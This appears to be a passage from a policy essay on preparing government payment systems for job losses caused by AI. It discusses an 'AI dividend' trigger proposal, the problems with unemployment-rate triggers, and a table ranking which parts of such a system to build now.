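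In April 2026 Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed payments that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to a memo from his team quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. The money would come from a tax on AI use, shares in leading AI companies, and changes to tax rules that encourage firms to invest in AI when it reduces work. Some of it would fund training and AI oversight. Bores compares the plan to fire insurance and thinks the chance to pass it will be gone once jobs have disappeared and wealth is concentrated.

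A trigger partly reduces that worry, because opponents would have to repeal an existing law, which is usually harder than blocking a new one. But until payments began, the trigger would have no organised recipients, the group that defends existing benefits in Pierson's account. A small programme already has recipients and trained staff, and officials have had time to find its faults.

Fire insurance also works because the insurer already has money and both sides can tell when a house has burned down. Each of Bores's funding sources would take time to build, and a law would have to define "meaningfully displaces" with a number.

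### How triggers fail

The November 2026 jobs report shows how hard that number is to choose. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the United States lost 6,000 jobs while unemployment fell by 0.1 percentage points, because thousands of people left the labour force. Suppose a labour force of 170 million includes 7 million unemployed people, a rate of 4.1 per cent. If 200,000 of them stop looking for work, the rate falls to 4.0 per cent, even though nobody has found a job.

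Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak". Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks the labour force is probably not shrinking yet and warns against overreacting to one month's data. An automatic rule has to use the published figure, even when economists would wait for more data.

Payments triggered by the unemployment rate might never start. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast unemployment of only 6 per cent in the rapid scenario, below the rates of more than 7 per cent that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A law that started payments at 7 per cent would pay nothing in that scenario, even though millions of people would have left the labour force.

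The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better measure, because it falls when people give up looking, but it would still not show the cause. A law that required proof that AI was responsible would depend on a question researchers can't yet answer, as the dispute over the 1.5 million missing jobs shows. Counting losses in particular occupations would not solve this, since Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics can be poor at capturing the new jobs that technology creates. It would be simpler to pay out whatever the cause and accept that ordinary recessions would also start the payments.

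Late data is a smaller problem. The November figures came out on 4 December, along with revisions that removed 78,000 jobs from the two months before. If a law required the measure to stay past the threshold for three months in a row, payments could start a little over three months after it first crossed. Capital's share of income would be slower to use, because statisticians publish it quarterly and keep revising it.

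A trigger saves the time that legislators would spend arguing, but it doesn't speed up anything else, and a missing payment system could add years. If a trigger had gone off in Germany in May 2026, the direct payment mechanism would have had accounts for 19 per cent of residents. In the United States, a trigger that promised people 85 per cent of their old wages in 2020 would have relied on the same state computers whose limits forced Congress to choose a flat $600.

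One remedy is a law with two thresholds. If the share of people with jobs fell by one percentage point, officials would hire staff and open enrolment. If it fell by three points, payments would start. A false alarm at the first threshold would cost some wages and advertising, but would improve the register. Officials could test draft thresholds on past figures, as first published, to see how often they would have triggered action and how late.

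Triggers suit tax rates better than new payments, because a tax office can usually apply a higher rate to returns it already collects.

### Starting early without fixing the design

A government that builds for transformative AI in 2027 could lock in a poor design, as Congress did with state-run unemployment insurance in 1935.

In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. If he is right, a permanent dividend would compete with those jobs for money. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were divided on a universal basic income, with 37 per cent in favour and 38 per cent against. They expected it to reduce labour force participation by 2 percentage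 points, which would matter much less if firms no longer wanted workers.

These objections apply more to a permanent payment than to the systems behind it. A government could use the same register of people and their accounts to pay wages in a public jobs programme, relief in a recession or a dividend. To keep those choices open, officials could store the benefit formula separately from the register, so that they can change one without rebuilding the other. Parliament could give any early payment an expiry date, though recipients might still fight to keep the payment.

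Small tests can also find faults in a payment system before anyone depends on it. A government could send $20 to 100,000 randomly chosen adults for $2 million plus administration. If 4 per cent of the payments failed, officials could study those 4,000 cases to learn how many failed because of a closed account, a wrong name or a missing record. The test would not show how people would behave if they relied on the money.

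### Sorting the parts

The table applies the method to a rich country that has most of its residents on some official list but cannot yet pay all of them. The times come from past cases or the earlier worked examples. AI may shorten the software work in particular.

| Part | Time to build | When | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on data use, appeals, random error checks | No reliable figure | Start now | A court can't undo a disclosure, and existing benefits need the checks too |
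| Register of residents | About 2 to 6 years | Start now | Most schemes depend on it, and it would help in any crisis |
| Account details, with cards or cash as a backup | 10 weeks to more than 3 years | Start now | Useful in any recession, and the last few per cent take longest |
| Reporting of capital income and company owners | About 3 years | Start now | Raises revenue anyway, and taxes on capital depend on it |
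| Modern unemployment benefit software | About 6 years or more | Start now if the old system is failing | Useful in every recession, and lets parliament choose a formula |
| Public investment fund with a payout rule | About 18 years to pay $1,000 a year each | Start small now | Needs time to grow, and prices may rise first |
| Flat payment | Weeks, once the list and accounts exist | Draft and test | The need for it is uncertain, and people would come to rely on it |
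| Temporary wage-linked supplement | 1 to 8 months | Draft and test | Depends on wage records and flexible software |
| New consumption tax | 8 months to 11 years | Draft and test | Slow if states must agree, and hits poor households without a payment |
| Tax on AI or computing | About 18 months | Draft and test | Definitions may go out of date, and firms may avoid it |
| Higher taxes on capital | Weeks, if reporting exists | Draft, perhaps with a trigger | Quick to apply, but owners may become harder to tax |
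| Staff to find missing people | At least 3 months, plus training | Draft and test | Costly to keep idle, but a small trained team could teach others |
| Size of the payment | Weeks | Leave until needed | Depends on prices and revenue at the time |
| Individual accounts holding public shares | About 1 year | Leave until needed | A fund is easy to divide later, but accounts are hard to merge |
| Lifetime benefits linked to past wages | 18 months to more than 4 years | Leave until needed | Very hard to reverse, and tied to jobs that may vanish |

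Among the parts to start now, the limits on data use come first because the register should not open without them. Officials can ask for account details as they register people, and banks can report capital income under each person's registration number. The fund doesn't need any of this until it pays a dividend, so another team can set it up at the same time.

The fund is the least certain entry under "start now". It has the longest lead time by far, and the chance to get shares from AI companies may pass, but the fund does nothing for people who lose their jobs in the next few years. Someone who thinks markets already price AI correctly could reasonably move it to "draft and test". A small fund would at least let officials settle the rules on voting and payouts.

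Whether to upgrade unemployment benefit software early is also a close call, because better AI would shorten that work more than any other part. A country whose system already handles new formulas could wait, but an American state that waited would have to rely on its old mainframe through any ordinary recession in the meantime.

A short lead time doesn't always justify waiting. Officials could apply a higher tax rate on capital within weeks, but both Bores and Dynan and colleagues worry that a parliament might no longer be able to pass one. A rate rise that starts automatically when capital's share of income passes a set level would reduce that risk. Parliament would have to choose that level before knowing how much revenue it needed, but could lower the rate later if it had guessed badly.

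### Countries without a full register or wide bank access

A country where many adults have no identity papers or bank account should put nearly all its early effort into registering people and giving them a way to receive money. It would do best to do both at once. Suppose registration takes three years and opening accounts another two. Done one after the other, they take five years and, with the middle odds, have a 35 per cent chance of being late. If officials open a phone account or issue a card when they register each person, both jobs could finish in three years, which would lower the chance of being late to 18 per cent, the same reduction as starting two years earlier.

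Birth registration should begin at the same time, or each year's children will add to the backlog. Local officials also need a way to register people without papers, such as accepting a neighbour's word, and a way to pay in cash when a phone or fingerprint reader fails. Strict fingerprint checks should come last, because they could do even more damage with so many people unregistered than they did in the Indian state of Jharkhand.

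Several other parts would become less urgent. New unemployment benefit software helps few people if most workers have never had the insurance, and a wage-linked supplement is impractical without wage records. Detailed reporting on capital income may raise little revenue if the owners of the AI companies live abroad. The tax office would probably raise more at first by improving its consumption tax and making foreign AI providers register for it.

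A poor country might not be able to fund a large payment from its own taxes, because much of the income from AI could be earned in other countries. It could buy foreign shares, but that money could not then be spent on registering people for payments, and a small fund would pay little for many years. It might need outside finance, as the Marshall Islands has from the United States. A donor can transfer money to a government in a day, but the government still needs a way to pay its people.

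A country can start paying people before its register is complete. It could begin with whatever list it has, as Togo did with its voter list, and pay the people on it in an emergency. It could also send staff to register people in the districts where the list falls furthest short of the census.
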